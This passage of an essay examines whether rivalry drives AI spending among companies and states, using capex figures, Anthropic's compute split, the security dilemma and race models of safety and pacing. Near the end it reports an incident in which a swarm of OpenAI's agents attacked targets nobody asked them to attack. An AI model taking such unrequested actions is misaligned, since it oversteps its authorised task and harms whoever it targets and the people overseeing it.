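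Reported capex can also fall when a company is building just as much as before. In July, Hood said that Microsoft would start assuming that its data-centre buildings last 25 years instead of 15. This changes the accounting classification of some of its future leases, which will no longer count as capex. An economist looking only at the published totals might mistake this change for a cut in spending plans.

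So far, then, we haven't seen how these companies would respond if one of them chose to slow down.

### When capacity is spare

In July 2026, Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?* reported that Meta was planning to rent out some of its computing capacity. Zuckerberg had told shareholders in May that Meta had a use for all of it, but could rent it out if "we feel that we have overbuilt". An index of chip companies' shares fell 11% in two days, which suggests that investors took the plan as a sign that the boom might end.

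Meta instead raised the lower end of its spending forecast later that month and again in October. This counts against the idea that Meta was only building what it already needed, but either rivalry or a plan to sell capacity to others could explain it.

Being able to rent out a data centre also makes building one less risky. Suppose a data centre costs 100. It has a 50% chance of being worth 160 to Meta and a 50% chance of being useless to it. On average it is worth 80, so Meta shouldn't build it. If Meta could rent it out for 60 whenever it had no use for it, the average would be 110, and building would make sense. Some spare capacity may therefore result from a reasonable gamble, even without a rival.

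The deal between xAI and Anthropic is harder to explain by rivalry. SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month, although xAI and Anthropic compete to build frontier models. If SpaceX mainly wanted to be ahead, it would have to weigh this rent against the harm of strengthening a competitor.

SpaceX probably did help a rival by renting computing capacity to Anthropic, because capacity was scarce. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic says that its customers have consistently wanted more than its computing capacity could provide. If Anthropic could have found the same capacity elsewhere, the deal would have done SpaceX little harm, because by refusing it SpaceX would have lost the rent without slowing Anthropic down. The arrangement is growing, and Anthropic expects to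 pay about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is available.

SpaceX is still competing, however. It planned to invest $278 billion in its data centres in 2027, more than three times its total for 2026. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice after early 2027, so SpaceX could take the capacity back if it needed it for its own models.

Other competitors have even closer ties. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent computing capacity to it, resell its Claude models and compete with it. Suppose that for every $20 Google loses when customers move from its own model to Claude, it gains $8 through its shares and the extra computing capacity that Anthropic rents. Its net loss is $12, so it has less reason to spend money on keeping those customers.

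### Would a company without rivals do the same?

In October, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity". He said it might be more convenient to spread the capital spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". A monopolist would have more freedom to delay its spending.

Suppose a company earns 100 a month and would earn 120 with a better model. If it has no rivals, a month's delay costs it 20. If a rival would take half its present business during that month, the company would earn 50 instead of 120, and the delay would cost 70. The company wants the better model in either case, but it would pay much more to have it sooner if it has a rival. Rivalry may therefore have more effect on how fast companies build than on how much they eventually build.

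Alphabet's search business provides some evidence that rivalry drives spending. Its managers acknowledge that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. A search company with no rivals would be in no hurry to offer AI answers, because they would replace its own more profitable links (Arrow's replacement effect). Alphabet is offering them anyway, probably because people who want them could go to a competitor. It may also expect AI answers to earn more in future, or to lead people to search more often.

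A developer's revenue may grow more slowly when its models are no longer clearly the best. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then rose by 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, while others attribute it to seasonal changes in demand. But even 45% growth suggests that the market was expanding quickly enough for a developer to do well without being clearly ahead.

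### Serving customers or training the next model?

A company can use computing capacity to run existing models for customers or to develop new ones, and only developing new ones is directly a race in capability. The cloud companies' capital spending figures don't separate the two uses, but Klein notes that, broadly, Amazon and Oracle have focused on selling capacity, while Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX also need it for their own AI labs.

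Anthropic's prospectus gives a better idea of the split. Tom's Hardware used it to estimate how much computing went to each purpose:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| **Computing for paying customers** | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| **Computing for free users, at most** | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| **Computing for training, research and internal use, at least** | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

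Training, research and internal use took up about half of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025 and two-thirds in 2026, even though Anthropic had more demand than it could meet. Each dollar it spent on serving paying customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. At that rate, moving $1 billion of computing from research to customers would have brought in almost $7 billion, although the additional customers might have paid less.

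Anthropic gave up a lot of immediate revenue to develop its next models, so customers' existing orders can't explain how it used its computing capacity. It must have expected those models to be very valuable, either because they would earn more or because it would lose customers without them. Some of the research also made existing work cheaper. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5.

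Some of the customer demand that cloud companies cite may come from the race among AI developers. Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. If it keeps using two-thirds of its computing capacity for research and its own work, about $180 billion of that total will pay for those uses.

However, Anthropic will pay that $180 billion over seven to ten years, while the three cloud companies expected to spend about $590 billion in 2026 alone. The cloud companies must be relying on many other customers, although some of those, such as OpenAI, are developers too. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73% expected to increase it.

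We can't work out from the companies' accounts how much of the total spending comes from rivalry, because a chip costs the same whatever the reason for buying it. Ordinary demand explains the spending most convincingly at Amazon, which mainly sells capacity to others, and least convincingly at Meta, which was still only planning a cloud business in July 2026. However, better AI may also have helped Meta sell advertising.

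Even with better financial accounts, it would be hard to see companies reacting to one another. Anthropic links its revenue to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. If a company ordered more capacity in December 2026 because a competitor had released a better model, it might not arrive until 2028. By then, both companies would probably have released several more models.

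## Are states racing for AI capability?

In 2026, cloud executives explained their spending mainly by customer demand, while American politicians more often justify their AI policies by pointing to China. In November, President Donald Trump told CBS that he didn't mind "guardrails" on AI, but didn't want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He was worried about the country's rank rather than whether its AI was good enough for any particular job.

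A government doesn't have to want dominance to care about rank. It may only want to be safe from a rival that gets ahead.

### Why defence can start a race

The political scientist John Herz described this problem in 1950 and called it the security dilemma. When a country arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are only for protection, so the neighbour arms too. Both end up spending more without being any safer. In 1978, Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones.

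Suppose each of two countries wants just enough forces to stop an all-out attack by the other. If one defending unit can stop two attacking units, a country that faces 100 units needs only 50. Its rival then needs only 25, so both can feel secure with small forces. But if it takes three defending units to stop two attacking ones, a country that faces 100 units needs 150. Its rival then needs 225, the first country needs about 338, and the race never settles, as in the unstable version of Richardson's equations.

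Even then, the countries could avoid a race by buying only things that are useless for attack, such as fixed fortifications, because the rival would have no reason to respond. Combining Jervis's two conditions gives four cases:

| | Defence looks different from attack | Defence looks the same as attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defending is easier** | Little reason to race | Some alarm, but both sides can be secure |
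| **Attacking is easier** | A country's purchases reveal whether it plans to attack | Strongest pressure to race |

### How well does AI fit?

Defensive and offensive uses of AI often look the same. A model that finds flaws in software can help its user repair or exploit them, and an outsider can't tell which the user intends. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is ahead, and each may build more in case it is behind.

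It is much less certain whether AI makes attacking easier. Rendall and colleagues review fears that AI could help invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It might also make missile defence work, and a country with a perfect defence could attack without fearing retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly.

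If AI became able to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months could become decisive before the other side had time to respond. A government that believed this would also have a strong reason to build such AI first. But Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government that does so won't spend much to be first.

The security dilemma fits military and cyber uses of AI fairly well, but not most others. A factory that uses AI to reduce waste doesn't frighten a foreign government, except that in the long run a richer country can afford a bigger army.

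### What does Washington want to win?

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 as "Winning the Race", opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to integrate AI into a variety of systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An imperfectly aligned AI system may not do what people intend. Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote both statements in *The AI Race Isn't Real*.

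American officials disagree about what winning the race would mean. Some see AGI as the prize. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, as *Against racing to AGI* reports. Senior members of the Biden administration also came to fear that China would reach AGI first, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the administration had restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

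The other view is that the race is for market share. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

These two aims lead to opposite policies on chips. Selling advanced chips to China helps a rival in a race to AGI, but in a race for customers, refusing to sell them gives Chinese companies a reason to make their own. The Trump administration has moved towards the second view by loosening the controls on Nvidia's H200 chip. The aims also create different kinds of demand, because a race to AGI requires the most capable models possible, while whoever sells the best value could win a race for customers.

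### What does Beijing want?

In 2017, China's State Council announced that the country should be a world leader in AI by 2030. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the policy also aimed at a safer, more comfortable and more convenient society.

China's later plans emphasize AI adoption. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its main purpose is to spread AI through existing industries, strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only as something China will "explore development paths" for. The government also hasn't tried to pool the country's computing capacity, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI.

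Chinese AI companies also spend far less than American ones. The developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This is weak evidence that China doesn't want a race, though, because its companies may be spending less for lack of chips and money. American controls limit the chips they can buy, and Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital.

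Some evidence points towards rivalry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in investment and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. A focus on adopting AI can also be competitive. The research institute Chatham House argues that for China, winning the AI race means using AI in its armed forces more effectively than any other country. Under a policy called civil–military fusion, the Chinese government expects private companies to help modernize the armed forces.

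Trump said in the November interview that China "has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, disputed this in *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), a report by the state-run newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times). She said that China has built a fairly complete system of AI regulation, with special rules for human-like AI and for agents, and that competition over AI doesn't have to be zero-sum. A state newspaper would be unlikely to publish the opposite view, but anyone can check whether the rules exist.

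### Europe and the Gulf

European governments are reacting mainly to two other countries: the United States, whose technology they depend on, and Russia, which they fear.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, describes a €20 billion European Commission initiative to build "gigafactories", each with 100,000 AI chips. In February 2025, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced about €110 billion in investment pledges for French AI. The institute says that European governments want to compete at the frontier and to rely less on American companies. To compete at the frontier, a government has to match the best models, but for independence it needs only an adequate model that it controls.

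Chatham House considers Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine a major reason for the renewed interest in military AI. EU members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier, and a growing share went to new technology. Governments also hope that military AI will ease shortages of soldiers and create jobs at home. Chatham House concludes that they pursue it as often to address such weaknesses as to reach the frontier.

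The Gulf states also face a military rival in Iran. Ukrainian drone specialists have helped Gulf Arab countries defend themselves against Iranian drones. These countries clearly want protection from a rival's technology, but that doesn't show that they are investing in data centres for the same reason.

### How much do governments buy?

Governments spend much less on AI than companies do, although they talk about the race more. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $1.8 billion every 19 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

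The comparison is rough because the Pentagon's request is older and doesn't cover everything the government spends on AI. But even a request 20 times as large, $36 billion, would be only about 5% of the four companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026. Chatham House cites a broader estimate, that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. Even if all of that had been for AI, it would have come to less than $11 billion a year, also a small fraction of what the four companies plan to spend.

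State purchases therefore can't explain much of the demand for AI, though they may still matter to particular companies. For example, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, launched in December 2025, offers models from several developers to a staff of 3 million.

### How governments raise demand without buying

A government can also lead companies to spend more by making AI cheaper or less risky to build. The AI Action Plan called for faster approval of AI infrastructure and fewer regulations. Such measures in effect lower the cost of capability, which raises spending in the margin model but not in Tullock's contest.

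Fear of China is a common argument for lighter AI rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican saying that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". At a 2025 Senate hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

A government can also reduce investors' risk without spending anything. The AI Now Institute argues that the idea of a race makes the largest AI companies seem too strategically important to be allowed to fail. If investors expect the government to rescue a company, they will lend to it at lower interest rates, so it can build more.

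Export controls reduce a rival's AI capability in the short run, but they may also increase its spending and eventually give it a chip industry of its own. Suppose a Chinese lab spends $100 on American chips and gets 100 units of computing. After a ban, it has to buy Chinese chips that cost twice as much for the same computing. If it keeps its budget at $100, it gets only 50 units. If it is determined to keep up, it has to spend $200, and the money goes to Chinese chipmakers, who can use it to improve. Controls also encourage Chinese labs to get more out of each chip.

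American chip companies lost a large market because of the same controls. Nvidia has been promoting "sovereign AI", its term for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workers. The AI Now Institute sees this as a way for Nvidia to find customers besides the big cloud companies. Some of the demand that appears to come from rivalry between countries may therefore be partly due to Nvidia's marketing.

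### The case that there is no race

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander argues that no country won a race for electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. Alexander says the same of cars and computers. He considers nuclear weapons an exception because a country either had them or didn't. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has slightly worse technology instead of none.

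He makes an exception for a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind finds its rival centuries ahead, but he thinks nobody would have time to make such an AI safe. He criticizes people who call AI an ordinary technology when discussing safety but a decisive one when discussing China.

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line and that leads don't last. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked, but other developers learned that models could get better results by reasoning for longer before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. They could use those exchanges to train their own models.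 A country that speeds up its AI development may therefore speed up its rival's too.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips. Both technologies depend on factories and practical experience, which are much harder to copy than a published idea. An American lead in chips might therefore outlast a lead in models.

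These objections are strong against the idea of one race with one winner, but weaker against the idea that rivalry keeps demand growing. That second idea depends on leads being valuable but temporary.

### Who benefits from the idea?

According to a critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the idea of a race for global dominance comes almost entirely from the West, and the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has called the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", as his co-author writes in Transformer.

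Their Transformer article describes how companies have benefited from the idea of a race with China. Scale AI, which had a $249 million Pentagon contract, bought a full-page newspaper ad in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI". The article also cites a New Yorker report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

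Companies' motives for saying that China is racing can't settle whether it is, because a claim can be useful to a company and still be true. But those motives are a reason to give little weight to what companies say about China and more to what its government does. The historian Niall Ferguson does think the superpowers are racing. His working paper, published by the Hoover Institution (2026), describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

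### When belief is enough

The sceptics' strongest worry is that belief in a race may start one. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that if China's leaders accept American claims that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world, their logical response is to catch up or to stop the leader. Arbel and Tokson make the same argument using the security dilemma, in which each country's investment seems to confirm the other's fears.

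Whether belief can have this effect depends on the payoffs. Suppose two countries, A and B, both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but the worst outcome for each is to hold back while the other races:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 8 |
| **A races** | A 8, B 0 | A 4, B 4 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, A does better to hold back too. But if A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will race, holding back is worth 5 on average and racing is worth 6. In this example, A should race whenever it thinks B is more than one-third likely to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, speeches about a race can start one even if neither country wanted it.

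What each advertising agency believed the other would do made no difference, because each did better by buying whether or not the other did. The countries would be in the same position if racing alone were worth 12 to each instead of 8. So the effect of rhetoric depends partly on how much a lead is worth, which is also disputed. Calmer language might prevent a race if Alexander is right that most leads are small and temporary, but it probably wouldn't if a lead would give lasting dominance.

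Trump told CBS, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." Someone certain of that should race in either version of the game.

There is a little evidence that American rhetoric affects China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan to win the AI race. A Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. But one person's comment can't show that Chinese policy changed.

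### Which steps followed a rival's?

If countries are racing, we should be able to find cases in which one country acted because another had. The order of events isn't enough to show this, since both countries may be responding to the same new technology.

| Earlier event | Later step | Was it a reaction? |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan, 2017 | More American spending on military AI | Probably, at least in part |
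| American chip controls, 2022 | Chinese limits on exports of gallium and germanium | Yes |
| American chip controls, 2022 | China's $47.5 billion chip fund, 2024 | Partly |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order | No |
| American investment in AGI | China's AI+ Initiative | Little sign of it |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | European spending on military AI | Yes, but to Russia's war |

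American officials said openly that they were responding to China. Mark Esper, then defense secretary, cited China's ambitions in 2019 when he asked technology companies to work with the military. In 2021, a national commission warned about China's "plans, resources and progress" and recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. But officials may cite China even when it isn't their real reason. Sacks, the New America researcher, says people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. American work on a national AI policy also began before China's plan, under the Obama administration in 2016.

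China's response to the chip controls is the clearest case on its side. Werner describes China's limits on gallium and germanium, two materials used to make chips, as retaliation. China also sped up development of its own chipmaking tools. The $47.5 billion fund is harder to interpret because it was the third of its kind in a decade, and the first two came before the controls. China already wanted its own chip industry, and the controls made building one more urgent.

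The R1 case shows how a country can appear to react when it hasn't. Sacks, Trump's adviser, said R1 proved Trump was right to repeal Biden's order, which had required AI companies to report safety information. But Trump repealed the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can hardly have been the reason.

China's AI+ Initiative seems to serve mainly domestic goals. It resembles the Internet+ initiative of 2015, which promoted the use of the internet across the economy. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the new plan is very much in line with how Chinese leaders imagined AI six years earlier. If those leaders had been reacting to the American race for AGI, we would expect their goals to have changed once that race began.

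The war in Ukraine provides the most direct evidence of military rivalry. Both armies use drones that can identify and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. According to Chatham House, Ukrainian systems routinely outperform those of Western companies. Ukraine gained that advantage largely by testing cheap drones in battle and improving them quickly. Its army urgently needs better AI than its enemy has, but not necessarily the most capable model in the world.

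## Can shared danger or agreement slow the race?

Some dangers of advanced AI would reach everyone, including the company or country that built it, whereas a better drone endangers only the enemy. This shared danger could give rivals a reason to slow down. Whether they do depends on how much they fear a disaster compared with losing the race, and on whether slowing down while others continue would make anyone safer.

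### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by skimping on safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

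A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5, both know that one is 0.3 ahead in capability, and the leader plans to be completely safe. The follower can win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7. Winning this way is worth almost 0.7 to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth only 0.5. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety to 0.6. The follower would now have to go below 0.3 to win, which would be worth less to it than the 0.3 it gets by staying behind. The leader wins, as it would have with no rival, but the chance of a disaster is now 40%.

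The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely in this model. However, extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks. Information about the teams' capabilities also raises the danger. A team that sees a rival just behind it has reason to think that a small cut in safety will decide the race, while a team that doesn't know where anyone stands has little reason to think so.

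So fear of a shared disaster doesn't necessarily make rivals careful. But the teams in the model choose their level of safety only once, and one of them always builds the AI, so we can't learn from the model whether rivals who watched each other's progress would slow down together.

### When is it worth waiting for safety?

Fudenberg and Koh studied that situation with two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Firm i's profit at any moment is

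exp(αA_i − βA_j)

Here A_i is the firm's own capability and A_j is its rival's. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing in this model, so danger is the only reason to slow down.

Safety also improves, at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the current safety level. Above that level, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate of disasters, so a hazard of 0.10 means an almost 10% chance of disaster each year.

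Suppose the firms start level at the safety threshold. They discount the future at 15% a year, α − β is 0.1, and g is 0.5. If both pace, advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow by 5% a year without risk. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year until a disaster. For a constant hazard λ, the value of all future profits, as a multiple of the current yearly profit, is:

pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β))

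racing = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

| Hazard | If both pace | If both race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 |

The two are equal when the hazard is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.05, which is the growth the firms give up by pacing. If the danger increases as capability moves further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is under the increasing danger. When the effective hazard is below 0.05, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, because either one can guarantee itself more by racing, whatever its rival does.

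### Why both may race anyway

With a hazard of 0.10, both firms would be better off if both paced, but they may still race. The danger depends on whichever firm is more capable, so a firm that slows down alone reduces the danger only until its rival catches up. If the firms are already level, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger at all.

Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, and a firm at the safety threshold is half a unit ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader paces for a year, it avoids a nearly 10% chance of disaster, but its rival catches up. The leader ends the year with half a unit less capability than if it had raced, which lowers its later profits by about 14%, so it does better to keep racing. If both firms paced for the year, each would lose only about 5% of its later profits and avoid the same danger.

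In general, the result depends on the effective hazard:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing |

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as it did for the two countries in the stag hunt. Above 0.15, a firm with a lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

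An agreement also has to come early enough. If capability is already well ahead of safety, a pause leaves both firms exposed to the danger while they give up growth. With a hazard of 0.10, two evenly matched firms would rather keep racing if safety needed more than about 3.2 years to catch up.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by waiting. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits in the table fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. Racing is then no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.10.

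All of this assumes that the firms agree on the danger. If one firm estimates the hazard at 0.10 and the other at 0.02, the second will race, and racing may then be the best choice for the first as well. In reality, there are more than two developers, and they disagree about the danger.

### Progress that rivals can't see

Two firms can keep each other pacing if each agrees to pace as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other stops. The threat works only if each can see what the other is doing, but AI developers often use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not know about them.

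Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, during which a firm's progress is hidden from its rival and earns nothing. With the numbers above, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 5.8 years if the hazard is 0.10, but only about one year if it is 0.06. If the lag is longer, a firm gains by racing in secret, because it keeps its lead after its rival finds out and responds.

Information makes pacing easier in this model, while in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it makes a disaster more likely. The difference is that teams in the Armstrong model can't respond to what they learn about one another after choosing a level of safety. Openness about capabilities is therefore more likely to help if rivals can still change course.

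### Does speed serve the racer?

Grace argues that rivals can race hard to build AI even if racing isn't in their interest, just as chess champions could play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She thinks this matters because people use the race to justify putting others at risk and giving up on coordination, since they assume that their rivals are committed to winning. If speed doesn't serve the rivals either, it may be possible to persuade them to slow down.

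In Fudenberg and Koh's model, Grace is right only when the effective hazard is high, and nobody knows how high it actually is.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger isn't fixed, because it depends on how carefully developers build and whether they are willing to hold a model back. He says a careful company near the front can make everyone safer, because other companies copy its practices to attract staff and customers. He calls this a "race to the top" and accepts that such a company also speeds up the field by being ahead.

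In a response to the essay, thezvi says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely or would realize if it couldn't. If several developers reason the same way, each may also think that it is the careful one and that a rival's victory would be close to a disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this is high enmity, which makes everyone take more risks.

### A tax or a common limit

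Rivals can also waste money on a race that isn't dangerous. Robert Frank proposes taxing positional competition, as governments tax pollution, or setting a limit that applies to everyone.

When one of the two advertising agencies buys a model for 10, it takes clients worth 20 from the other. A tax of 20 on each purchase would make the buyer pay for that loss. An agency would then pay 30 to gain 20, so neither would buy. But if the model also saved 15 in staff time, an agency would pay 30 to gain 35, and both would still buy. A ban would stop useful purchases as well as wasteful ones.

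To set such a tax, a government would have to know how much of a purchase's value comes at rivals' expense. A tax may also leave the competitors' total spending unchanged. In Tullock's contest, two rivals together spend 50 competing for a prize of 100, whatever the price of capability. If a tax doubles that price, they still spend 50, but 25 of it goes to the government.

A limit on developers could also slow the race among users. If a new model came out every two years instead of every year, the agencies would pay for upgrades half as often and keep the same clients. Customers with work that existing models do badly would wait longer for a better model. But to enforce such a limit, developers would need something as easy to count as the battleships that the Washington Treaty limited.

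### Two companies slow down

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a certain level of capability. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development. Anthropic said that all the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

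In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

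Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, and xAI's Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan.

Both companies later slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next frontier model until January.

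NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its pause as having a "real competitive cost", but gives no figure. We know that Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A typical lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could erase most of a developer's lead.

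The actual loss is probably smaller. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the delay. But the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

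The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, roughly four to six times as long. He calls the 14 days a first small step, but competition may also explain why the wait is so short.

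Häggström (2026) considers the promise hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that AI might become extremely dangerous after only six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days, while the waits Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

### Did rivals follow?

OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, but there is little sign that other developers matched the pauses. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's September proposal. Google released these models before Anthropic announced its delay, so it can't have been refusing to match that delay, and it would have done much of the work on them earlier. We would learn more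 from knowing when each company starts training its next model.

OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside each company could help. But thezvi says evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

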